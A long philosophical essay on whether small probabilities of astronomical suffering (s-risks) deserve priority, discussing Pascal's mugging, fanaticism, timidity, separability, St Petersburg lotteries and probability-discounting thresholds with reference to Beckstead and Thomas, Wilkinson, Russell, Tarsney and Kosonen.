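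The combined probability depends on whether the routes are independent. Suppose that all five require a single condition with a probability of 1 in 500, and that each has an even chance of leading to disaster once the condition holds. Each route still has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but their combined probability is slightly below 1 in 500, because none can lead to disaster without the condition. Such conditions are easy to find. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals a basic risk factor for s-risks, since severe misery would remain relatively limited if the number of individuals were fixed. If digital minds were proved impossible, animal farming and tyranny would still need some other way to reach astronomical numbers, most likely the settlement of space, although the Center for Reducing Suffering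 is right that the proof would not directly remove their dangers.

Even if the routes are independent, their combined probability cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so ten routes at 10<sup>−20</sup> each give at most 10<sup>−19</sup>. The argument therefore works only if at least one route is already reasonably likely or if there are an enormous number of routes, and the second case raises the question of what counts as one scenario.

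Familiar mechanisms are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim. Tyrants have inflicted suffering deliberately, and farming inflicts it through indifference. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion around 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. This suggests that people who gain the power to cause suffering on a larger scale may well use it if it is profitable. It does not establish that anyone will gain that power on an astronomical scale, or that the indifference will last. DiGiovanni mentions cultivated meat and the spread of moral concern to more kinds of beings as reasons it might not.

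New technology could make suffering possible on a much larger scale. Tomasik points out that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that a civilisation capturing more could run many orders of magnitude more computation. Unless very little of that computation involved suffering, total suffering would probably rise. But technology also makes suffering easier to prevent, so its growth raises the probability of an s-risk only if people's willingness to prevent suffering fails to keep up. 80,000 Hours notes that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks, and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, although it is unclear whether life has improved over history.

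If the definition of an s-risk is broad, a larger population makes one considerably more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk would count the creation of 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings as an s-risk even in a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, or less than one person in today's world. A population that large could avoid an s-risk only by preventing suffering almost perfectly. This higher probability doesn't make futures worse than extinction any more likely, and those futures are the reason many people worry about s-risks.

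Daniel adds that people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and so underestimate the chance of unprecedented events. The same bias can make an outcome seem more likely than it is when a vivid story depicts it. His talk opens with such a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator makes an uploaded human mind live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds.

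He also argues, more usefully, that s-risks do not require anyone to be cruel. He thinks it very unlikely that humans will build an AI whose final goal is suffering. But early digital minds might be unable to tell anyone that they were suffering, an AI with an unrelated goal might cause suffering as a means to it, and agents that all dislike suffering might still cause it in a conflict. If he is right, the rarity of sadism is little reason to expect s-risks to be rare.

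Listing the conditions for a single route to an s-risk makes that route look less likely, just as listing many routes makes the s-risk look more likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that someone builds computers able to run minds on a vast scale, a 1 in 2 chance that such minds can suffer, a 1 in 5 chance that someone creates astronomical numbers of them, and a 1 in 50 chance that many of them suffer severely without anyone stopping it. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the product is 1 in 1,000. All four numbers are invented, and if each were three times too high, the true answer would be 1 in 81,000. The figure in option 2 is very easy to arrive at, so it deserves little weight without evidence for its parts.

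### Risks of one in a million

Another way to defend work on s-risks is to argue that, even if their probability is very low, the work is not Pascalian, because it does not rely on vast stakes to make up for an absurdly small chance. People routinely take precautions against risks of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and most of us consider this prudent.

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is perhaps between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still use aircraft that can land on one engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Any single precaution only slightly reduces an already small risk, and a pilot who skipped the training would probably never need it, but few people think pilots foolish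 for practising. Similarly, perhaps one in a million buildings or fewer collapses each year, and people praise careful inspectors even though a careless inspection would usually do no harm.

Asteroid defence deals with even lower odds. The chance of a collision large enough to devastate the planet is around 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for one. The chance of casting the deciding vote in an election can be lower still. With *n* voters, it is roughly between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, depending on how close the race is, so with 100 million voters it could be as low as 1 in 100 million. But if the better government is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, even a vote with that chance has a total expected value of $1,000, which gives a public-spirited person a reason to vote.

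An argument that airlines overspend on safety, or that asteroid researchers should work on something else, would be an ordinary disagreement about costs and benefits, and it would not show that a one-in-a-million risk is too small to consider at all. The examples leave open whether the same reasoning holds at 10<sup>−60</sup>, or even at 10<sup>−10</sup>. They do count against the common mistake of assuming that anyone working on a 1-in-1,000 risk has fallen for Pascal's wager. A risk a hundred times less likely is, other things equal, a hundred times less important, but it may still be important enough to work on.

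The comparison with aviation is weak because s-risks have no track record. Engineers know from millions of flights how often engines fail, but nobody can check whether the probability of an s-risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or to 10<sup>−20</sup>.

### Well-supported and poorly supported probabilities

Some people conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. On this view, a probability is Pascalian when it lacks robust support and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a new asteroid-tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction, estimated from statistical models built on long observation. That chance would not be Pascalian, and we should use it in the calculation as it stands. Voting supports the same conclusion. The case for voting seems equally strong whether an election affects a million people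 or a trillion, as long as the chance of deciding it falls in proportion to the number affected.

Daniel argues that concern about s-risks differs from Pascal's wager because it is based on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world. Pascal relied on one ancient collection of books, which gives no good reason to think one hell more probable than another. But Daniel claims only that such reasoning could in principle show that the probability of s-risks is not negligible.

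Estimates of the probability of s-risks are unreliable because different methods give very different answers. Kokotajlo guessed that one accident had a 1 in 30,000 chance of happening. Solomonoff induction could give a far lower figure. If specifying a future in which an AI simulates suffering minds takes a program of more than 200 bits, the starting probability is below 2<sup>−200</sup>, or about 10<sup>−60</sup>. That figure is no more trustworthy than the guess, because it is calculated before considering any evidence. The same method could have given a tiny starting probability to many things that now exist, such as factory farms.

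A very uncertain probability is not necessarily a very low one. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a catastrophe has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> but thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in 1,000. Their overall probability is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the higher figure. To get a much lower number, a sceptic has to argue that the 1 in 1,000 figure deserves far less than 10% credence.

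Options 2 and 3 also do not differ in the quality of their evidence, because in the example the agent knows both probabilities. The chance of 66 heads in a row is about as low as the probability in option 3, and few probabilities are better supported. Anyone who would still refuse option 3 if its catastrophe depended on such a run of heads needs a reason other than the quality of the evidence.

### Adjusting for error

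One can build doubt about an estimate into the estimate itself and then take the result at face value, instead of sorting probabilities into Pascalian and respectable ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed doing this with Bayes' rule. Before we look at an estimate, we have some idea of how much good a typical opportunity does. This is our prior, and a noisy estimate should move us only a little from it.

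If both the prior and the error follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

*m* + *w*(*e* − *m*), where *w* = *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²).

Here the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *v*, and the estimate *e* has an error with standard deviation *s*. Suppose that opportunities prevent 100 units of expected suffering on average, with a standard deviation of 100.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
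|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0099 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 101 |

The estimates of 1,000 and 10,000 are for the expected suffering that options 2 and 3 prevent, respectively. If each were a guess with an error as large as the estimate, option 2 would come out slightly ahead. An offer from a mugger who promised still more would rank even lower, because the error would grow with the promise.

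This result depends heavily on the prior being a bell curve. With a mean and standard deviation of 100, an opportunity worth 10,000 units lies 99 standard deviations above the mean, so the prior treats it as practically impossible. Some critics reply that the good done by different opportunities varies by orders of magnitude and that the prior should have a heavy tail. Suppose the prior is lognormal, with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and that errors are also typically a factor of ten. An estimate of 10,000 then has an adjusted median of 1,000 and an adjusted mean of about 3,800.

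With a power law, the adjustment reduces very large claims even less. If the Pareto index is 1.16 and errors are again typically a factor of ten, it divides any sufficiently large estimate by about 33, so a claim a billion times larger than another remains a billion times larger. It would lose that advantage only if larger claims also had much larger errors, measured in orders of magnitude. That is plausible for a stranger who claims magic powers but less obvious for a forecast about technology.

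People who accept tail dominance have some reason to choose a heavy-tailed prior, because opportunities to prevent suffering may vary as widely as the suffering itself. They don't have to choose one, since the worst outcomes may also be the hardest to influence. But if they argue for working on worst cases by assuming that future suffering has a fat tail, they need to justify using a thin-tailed prior to reject a Pascal's mugging.

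## Why fanaticism about suffering is hard to reject

Adjusting for error does not settle what to do about option 3, because its probability is known. Anyone who would refuse it no matter how much suffering was at stake denies negative fanaticism, and that denial has consequences that are hard to accept.

The usual reason for rejecting fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson gives this intuition little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly even when the stakes are ordinary. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes mostly concern risks of about 1%, so they are a better reason to distrust people who dismiss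 option 2 than people who reject option 3. Still, they show that a chance can feel like zero to us when we plainly shouldn't ignore it.

### Fifty thousand small steps

In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, the devil offers a dying person longer and longer extensions of happy life, each slightly less certain than the one before. A similar sequence can be built with suffering. It starts with someone facing a year of agony for certain. At each step, the agony becomes ten times longer and its probability falls by 0.1%.

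| Step | Years of agony | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| *n* | 10<sup>*n*</sup> | 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | about 1.9 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |

Each step seems to make things worse, since hardly anyone would accept ten times as much agony for such a small reduction in its probability. But after 50,000 steps the person will almost certainly not suffer at all, and most people would much prefer that to a guaranteed year of agony.

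These judgements conflict if "worse than" is transitive, meaning that whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C. One way to resolve the conflict is to accept that the last prospect is worse than the first, which leads to negative fanaticism. Another is to accept negative timidity, the view that a slight rise in the probability of some bad outcome can outweigh any reduction in its size. On this view, at least one step does not make things worse, and would not even if it multiplied the agony by a trillion instead of ten. The third is to deny that "worse than" is transitive.

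The argument works whatever the exact numbers are, as long as, at every point, some increase in suffering makes up for some small fall in probability. Supposing that the probabilities approach a threshold without ever reaching it doesn't help, because one small step could land exactly on the threshold and the next could go just below it.

Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, have argued against transitivity for other reasons. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to follow them, but they think it fair to become somewhat more confident that transitivity fails, since they raise new problems for the other two views and none for rejecting transitivity.

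The sequence does not lead to option 3. Starting from the 100 units in option 1, the probability falls to 10<sup>−20</sup> after about 46,000 steps, by which point the suffering is roughly 10<sup>46,000</sup> units, compared with only 10<sup>24</sup> in option 3. A different sequence could go from option 2 to option 3 in about 39,000 steps that each lower the probability by 0.1%. But each step would increase the suffering by only 0.106%, and it is far from obvious that this makes things worse. The argument therefore challenges people who would refuse every bet at 10<sup>−20</sup>, but it is much less of a challenge to people who merely think that option 3 offers too little.

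### The case against negative timidity

Beckstead and Thomas find the positive and negative versions of timidity about equally counterintuitive, but they think their arguments are especially strong against the negative one. Under expected value theory, negative timidity requires a limit on how bad things can be. Such a limit is hard to believe in, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Negative timidity also tends to come with an extreme willingness to gamble. For a slightly better chance of avoiding some harm, a negatively timid agent will sometimes accept any increase in how bad the harm would be, however large.

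This holds even for harms that were unlikely to begin with. One of their examples can be adapted from saving lives to causing suffering. Suppose a raffle has a 1 in 10 chance of setting off a machine that tortures 1,000 people. An engineer changes the machine so that it tortures 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance that it fails and tortures only 999. This is surely much worse. The engineer then changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on, keeping the failure rate at 1%. After 1,000 changes, the machine tortures 10<sup>1,003</sup> people with a probability of 0.099 and nobody if it fails.

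If every change makes things worse, the final machine is worse than the original. Someone who is negatively timid at these probabilities denies that the final machine is worse, so they must say that at least one change did not make things worse. For that change, a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing one person has to make up for a nearly 1 in 10 chance of torturing ten times as many people. This is much harder to accept than a general reluctance to act on tiny chances.

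Wilkinson raises a different problem, about scale. Suppose someone thinks that 10<sup>24</sup> units of suffering at a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> are worse than one unit for certain, but that no amount at that probability is worse than 100 units for certain. If we multiply both amounts in the first comparison by 100, the choice is between 10<sup>26</sup> units at the same probability and 100 units for certain. The person's ranking changes, although the probabilities and the ratio between the amounts stay the same. Wilkinson finds this incoherent when the amounts measure value itself, because each extra unit of badness is by definition equally bad, whereas each extra apple can matter less than the last.

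People who reject fanaticism could instead say that a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of suffering, however great, is never worse than certain suffering, however slight. Then there must be two probabilities between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 1, as close together as we like, such that a pinprick at the higher probability is at least as bad as any horror at the lower one, because otherwise a sequence of small steps would again lead to fanaticism. Bounded-below value functions generally have the problem with scale, while probability thresholds have this problem with tiny differences in probability.

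### Suffering in a distant galaxy

The separability argument concerns suffering that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas present it in terms of creating happy lives, but it works just as well for harms. Suppose there is a probability *p* that *n* people in a distant galaxy are suffering terribly, whatever we do. We have to choose between act B, which has a probability *q* of causing *n* people here to suffer in the same way, and act C, which has a probability *p* of causing *N* people here to suffer. Suppose also that *N* is a trillion times *n*, and that *p* is more than a trillion times *q*. Act C is clearly far worse, since it threatens far more people with a far higher probability.

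The table shows the total number of victims in both galaxies. C harms people here exactly when the people in the distant galaxy are suffering, while B harms people here only when the people there are not suffering.

| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Probability 1 − *p* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do neither | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Overall, B leads to *n* victims with probability *p* + *q*, and C leads to *n* + *N* victims with the very slightly lower probability *p*. If negative timidity is true, there are values of *n*, *p* and *q* for which this slight difference in probability outweighs any difference in the number of victims, so C is no worse than B. A negatively timid agent could then choose C, which is far more dangerous for the people here, because of what might be happening in another galaxy, even though the same agent would choose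 B if that galaxy were empty.

This violates separability, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on things neither option affects. Distance only makes the example more vivid. It would be just as strange for the choice to depend on unaffected suffering next door. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable but find this one too dramatic.

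In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson places the unaffected events in the past. The title comes from an old objection to the view that a population's value depends on its average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so prospective parents might need to study Egyptology. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face the same objection. The table stays the same if we replace the distant galaxy with events in ancient Egypt.

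Besides transitivity and separability, his argument uses stochastic dominance. Applied to suffering, this principle makes one prospect worse than another if it is at least as likely to contain any given amount of suffering or more, and more likely for some amount. By this principle, C is worse than B when we consider only the people here. Separability extends that verdict to the totals, and a sequence of such verdicts leads to fanaticism by small steps like the devil's. The argument does not assume that agents should maximise expected value.

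The requirement that events in Egypt coincide with the results of a present-day choice is rather artificial. As Russell explains, Wilkinson's related Indology argument avoids it by using uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists understand less well than Egypt and which has no connection with the choice. Suppose an agent doesn't regard a tiny chance of vast suffering as worse than a modest certain amount. If they are uncertain enough about the Indus Valley, with a substantial chance that life there was extremely good or extremely bad, adding this uncertainty to both options can make the tiny chance worse by stochastic dominance. But if fixed facts about the past never change a ranking, the agent would return to their original view on learning what happened there, whatever it was. They know this in advance, yet must rank the tiny chance as worse until they learn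 the facts.

### Russell's reply

These principles seem hard to deny, but Russell showed that separability and stochastic dominance are inconsistent if all that matters is the number of people affected. His proof uses St Petersburg lotteries over numbers of happy lives, but it also works with numbers of people suffering.

In lottery W, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first flip, 2 people suffer; if on the second, 4; if on the third, 8; and so on. Every possible number of victims is finite, but each possibility adds one victim to the expected number (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, ...), so the expected number is infinite.

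Lotteries X and Y use the same flips and one extra coin. In X, one person suffers if the extra coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the number of victims is twice the number in W, minus one. Y is the same with heads and tails reversed. The table covers cases where the first head comes on one of the first three flips.

| | Extra coin heads, flip 1 | Heads, flip 2 | Heads, flip 3 | Extra coin tails, flip 1 | Tails, flip 2 | Tails, flip 3 |
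|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X here, Y far away | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 victim, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8 victims. W is worse than X by stochastic dominance, and also worse than Y, which has the same probabilities as X.

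Suppose that W takes place both here and in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing W with X here is an improvement, whatever happens far away. Replacing W with Y in the distant galaxy is a further improvement. So X here and Y far away must be better than W in both places. But the last two rows of the table are identical. The number of victims is the same however the coins land, so neither prospect can be better than the other.

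Russell keeps stochastic dominance because giving it up would mean saying either that it matters morally which coins we flip, even when the chances are the same, or that an option certain to turn out worse may not be a worse option. He concludes that either separability is false as a general principle or more matters than the number of victims. For example, there might be a limit to how bad a single galaxy can become. One could then keep separability, but if every part of the universe had such a limit, total badness would also have a limit and negative fanaticism would be false. Either way, the general principle of separability cannot support fanaticism.

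A restricted version of separability might still do so. Wilkinson's shorter proof helps to show where the conflict comes from. In lottery H, a coin toss leads to a St Petersburg lottery if it lands heads and to no suffering if it lands tails. Lottery T reverses these outcomes and is equally bad. Suppose that H also takes place in a distant galaxy, using the same coin tosses. If H takes place here too, there is a 1/2 chance of no victims, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If T takes place here instead, there is a 1/2 chance of 2 victims rather than none, and the other chances are the same. The combination with T is therefore worse, although separability implies that the two combinations are equally bad.

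If the lottery had to stop after ten flips, this conflict would disappear. H in both places would then include a 1 in 2,048 chance of 2,048 victims that the other combination lacks, which would exactly make up for the missing 1/2 chance of 2 victims. The infinite lottery has no largest outcome to make up for that missing chance. If separability applies only to prospects with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent with stochastic dominance. This limited version still implies fanaticism, given that enough suffering in one place can always match suffering in another.

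Russell doubts that there is any good reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the general one. If the general principle is false, then distant events sometimes affect how we should rank our options, and we should be less confident about the finite cases too. This seems right, but it can be overstated. Adding infinitely many numbers in a different order can change their total, yet nobody concludes that order matters when adding up a restaurant bill. The comparison is imperfect, because we can prove that order doesn't matter for finite sums, while separability for finite prospects is still only an intuition. Wilkinson accepts that the version of the Egyptology argument that relies on general separability fails, but maintains that a similar argument can be defended with some care.

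The Indology argument has a similar problem. It relies on a reflection principle. Applied to suffering, this says that if one option would be no worse than another whatever we learned, it is no worse now. Fanatics must violate this principle themselves, because their view implies that some lotteries, like W, are worse than every one of their possible results. Suppose we compare two such lotteries, decided by separate coins, and the second has slightly worse results. By stochastic dominance, the second is worse. But once we learn the second lottery's result, the number of victims is finite, which is better than facing the first lottery. Since this is true whatever the result, the reflection principle implies that the second lottery is no worse than the first, which contradicts stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas count this sort of lottery as a serious objection to fanaticism, along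 with the fact that fanatics tend to give any chance of infinite suffering priority over every finite amount.

Another of Russell's results shows that limiting the value of happiness can produce fanaticism about suffering. It replaces the general reflection principle with a weaker version that covers only questions with finitely many answers. It also assumes that adding a fixed, unaffected background to every option never changes how the options rank.

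One of Russell's examples is an agent who maximises expected utility and for whom *n* happy lives have a utility of −2<sup>−*n*</sup>. This rises from −1 towards 0 without reaching it, so a very slight chance of happy lives, however many, is never worth a large certain loss. Adding the same background population to every option multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, which does not change the ranking. But if we extend the formula to miserable lives by counting each as minus one happy life, ten miserable lives have a utility of −1,024 and a hundred have about −1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The agent would therefore rather have ten for certain than a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of a hundred, whereas someone who ranked options by the expected number of miserable lives would take the gamble. With a few further assumptions, Russell proves that an agent who satisfies these principles must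 accept positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both.

He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He thinks every consistent position is very strange and that confidence in any of them would be premature.

### Why a general ban on fanaticism fails

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses weaker assumptions to argue against a stronger view, that rationality forbids fanatical choices. He points out that the standard definitions of fanaticism compare a certainty with a tiny chance, but real choices seldom look like this. When someone votes, for example, their candidate usually already has a fair chance of winning, and the vote raises it very slightly. Someone trying to prevent an s-risk may be in the same position. The risk might have a probability of 1 in 200, and a year's work might lower it by 10<sup>−10</sup>.

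People who find fanaticism absurd would presumably also object to large sacrifices for such small changes, so Tarsney defines a general ban that covers both cases. For suffering, the ban means that some certain worsening is bad enough, and some probability small enough, that it is always better to move that much probability, or less, from one outcome to a worse one than to accept the certain worsening. This holds however much worse the second outcome is and however likely it already was.

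He proves that this ban is incompatible with three other principles. The first is acyclicity, which rules out preferring B to A, C to B and A to C, or any longer cycle of preferences. The second is minimal dominance, which says that if one outcome is better than another, we should prefer having the better one for certain. The third is that any outcome can be made worse. This doesn't imply that badness is unlimited, since each additional harm might add less than the one before.

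We can illustrate the proof with an absurdly careless agent, who will accept a 1 in 3 chance of any amount of extra suffering to avoid one unit for certain. The example has three equally likely cases, and the numbers are units of suffering.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After step 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After step 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

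Each step removes one unit from every case and then adds four units to one of them. The agent regards each step as an improvement because it avoids one unit for certain in exchange for a 1 in 3 risk of four units. But after three steps, the agent faces four units for certain instead of three, which is plainly worse, so their preferences are circular. Someone who would accept only a 10<sup>−20</sup> risk to avoid one unit faces the same problem with 10<sup>20</sup> equally likely cases and as many steps.

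Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the only one of these principles that anyone could plausibly deny, and he doesn't entirely rule that out. An agent who ignores differences in probability below 10<sup>−15</sup> need not have any circle shorter than 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so it would be hard for anyone to exploit the agent in practice. Even so, he regards giving up acyclicity as a very serious drawback.

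Bounded utility functions and tail discounting are both compatible with the three principles, so neither can impose the general ban. Both sometimes favour acting on very small changes in probability. But the result does not show that we must be fanatical. If we also assume transitivity and that we can rank every pair of prospects, a form of fanaticism follows that is weak enough for even people with bounded utility functions to accept. Tarsney is inclined to deny that we can rank every pair.

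Tarsney recommends a middle position in which our preferences have gaps. At first, the agent in the table might have no preference among the four rows, except that they prefer three units for certain to four. Each time they choose a row, they then treat it as at least as good as the one they gave up. They can take the first two steps, but their earlier choices commit them to refusing the third, so they end up with the third row and avoid the certain loss. Tarsney says that acting this way might be unreasonable but is not obviously irrational.

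An agent with gaps of this kind could choose option 2 and turn down option 3 without contradicting themselves. But they could not say that rationality requires everyone to do the same, and people who find option 3 absurd usually want to say at least that.

### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Given these difficulties, even people who reject fanaticism should probably have some doubts. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a small doubt may be enough to make an agent fanatical. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might treat that uncertainty like any other and maximise expected utility across theories.

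Suppose an agent is 99% confident in a theory on which suffering counts in full up to a million units and not at all beyond that, and 1% confident in a theory with no limit. If both theories use the same unit, preventing the catastrophe in option 2 has an expected value of 1,000 on both theories, and therefore overall. Option 3 is worth almost nothing on the limited theory and 10,000 on the unlimited one, so its overall value is about 100, and the agent still prefers option 2. But if the catastrophe in option 3 contained 10<sup>26</sup> units instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, option 3 would be worth about 10,000 overall, and the agent would prefer it.

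Lowering the agent's credence in the unlimited theory only raises the amount of suffering required. At a credence of one in a billion, a catastrophe of about 10<sup>32</sup> units would match option 2. An agent with any nonzero credence in the theory is therefore fanatical, although a small credence can still keep them from making fanatical choices when the stakes are too low.

The general argument does not depend on comparing units across theories. It uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi developed for combining the preferences of different people. Suppose that each theory ranks prospects by expected utility, that the agent does too, and that the agent never goes against a ranking on which all the theories agree. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of those of the theories, with a positive weight for each:

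*u* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>

If one of these functions puts no limit on how bad suffering can be, then even with a tiny weight it makes the sum unlimited too. This holds unless another theory treats suffering as good without limit and cancels it out. Adding a theory that limits the badness of suffering does not limit the sum.

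The argument is most troubling for people who try to avoid fanaticism with a bounded utility function. They already accept expected utility theory for ordinary risks, so they need a reason not to apply it to moral uncertainty as well. Someone who rejected the theory because of cases like option 3 has no obvious reason to use it for moral uncertainty. Being completely certain that no fanatical theory is true would also block the argument, but that certainty is hard to justify when standard utilitarianism sets no limit on how bad suffering can be.

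Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably treat the conclusion as an objection to using expected utility theory for this kind of uncertainty. Gustafsson and Torpman defend an alternative in which agents follow the theory they find most probable and ignore the rest. This prevents a 1% credence in an unlimited theory from determining what they do, but it also means that, with two theories, someone who is 51% confident in one acts exactly as if they were certain of it. Others, such as Brian Weatherson, might deny that there are any interesting rules about how preferences should reflect moral uncertainty. On that view, if a theory that rejects fanaticism is true, an agent could act on it, and their doubts about it would not make them fanatical.

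## Ignoring small probabilities: thresholds and rules

The most direct way to refuse option 3 is to say that a chance of 10<sup>−20</sup> is too small to count. Under probability discounting, we treat any probability below some threshold as zero when deciding. This also deals with Pascal's mugging, as long as the mugger can't raise the chance that he is telling the truth when he raises the stakes.

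*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in response to his own St Petersburg game. The game works like the coin-flipping lotteries in Russell's proof, but with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on in place of victims. The expected winnings are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli answered that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected", even when the prize is enormous. He also saw that someone would have to decide how small a probability must be before it can be neglected.

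Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. Reasonable people usually ignore that chance. Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. He thought this difference would worry nobody. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested a much lower threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>). He treats a run of fifty tails from a fair coin as something that will not happen.

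Any of these gives the St Petersburg game a modest price. With Buffon's threshold only the first 13 flips matter and the game is worth about $13. With Condorcet's it is worth about $17, and with Monton's about $50. The thresholds differ more over risks:

| Risk | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as in option 2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
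| 1 in a million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| 10<sup>−20</sup>, as in option 3 | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

All three thresholds therefore produce the ranking many people want, with option 2 first, option 1 second and option 3 last. The middle row is a problem for Buffon and Condorcet because it would count against asteroid defence and much of aviation safety.

Monton's threshold fits those practices better, but it still permits a good deal of fanaticism. Suppose we replace option 3 with a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of 10<sup>19</sup> units of suffering. The expected suffering is still 10,000 units and the probability is above Monton's threshold, so removing this risk is better than option 2. If the probability were a third as large, we would ignore the same catastrophe, even if it became a trillion times worse. Kosonen, following Beckstead and Thomas, concludes that no threshold rules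 out all the objectionable choices and only those. A vague threshold would make the boundary less abrupt, but some very small probabilities would still be clearly above it.

### Whether a threshold can be more than personal

Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. A threshold of 1/2 would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but people may choose for themselves anywhere in between. Kosonen finds this plausible for a person's own preferences but less plausible in ethics, where the question is which of two prospects is better. Two people with different thresholds can each take the risks they like with their own lives. But if they are deciding whether to protect strangers from a one-in-a-million disaster, one will think it worth a great deal of effort and the other none, and it is hard to accept that both are right.

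Buffon's reason for his threshold also applies poorly to repeated risks and large groups, because it is based on how a man feels about his own chance of dying today. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which few people would ignore. If eight billion people each faced that risk for one day, we should expect 800,000 deaths.

One of Kosonen's examples shows that discounting small probabilities can give different verdicts for individuals and for the group. Someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd during a celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is below the threshold. If we discount that chance, the shot is good for every individual, but the bullet will very probably injure somebody. Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities must give up the principle that a prospect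 is better overall whenever it is better for everyone. An ethical threshold therefore can't just be the one that each affected person would use for themselves.

Another possible reason to ignore small probabilities is that people are bad at estimating them. A reader who commented on *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without a cut-off, the reader would probably have tried hard not to move. This suggests a non-arbitrary threshold at the point where our estimates stop being informative. But that point depends on the subject, and poor estimates give us no reason to ignore a probability we know, such as the one in option 3.

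A third reason to ignore small probabilities comes from absolute moral priorities. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers people who think we must never kill an innocent person to prevent any number of headaches. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this view only by treating the death as infinitely bad. Any chance of causing the death is then infinitely bad too, so nobody may drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because every drive carries a slight risk of killing someone. If risks below some threshold can be ignored, people can keep the absolute priority and still make the trip.

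This argument implies that the threshold must be higher than the risks we may impose on others for trivial reasons. The chance of a fatal accident on a drive of a few miles is perhaps 1 in 20 million. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds are above that, but Monton's is far below it. But the limit applies only to people who accept such absolute priorities. Everyone else can justify the drive by treating the death as very bad but not infinitely bad.

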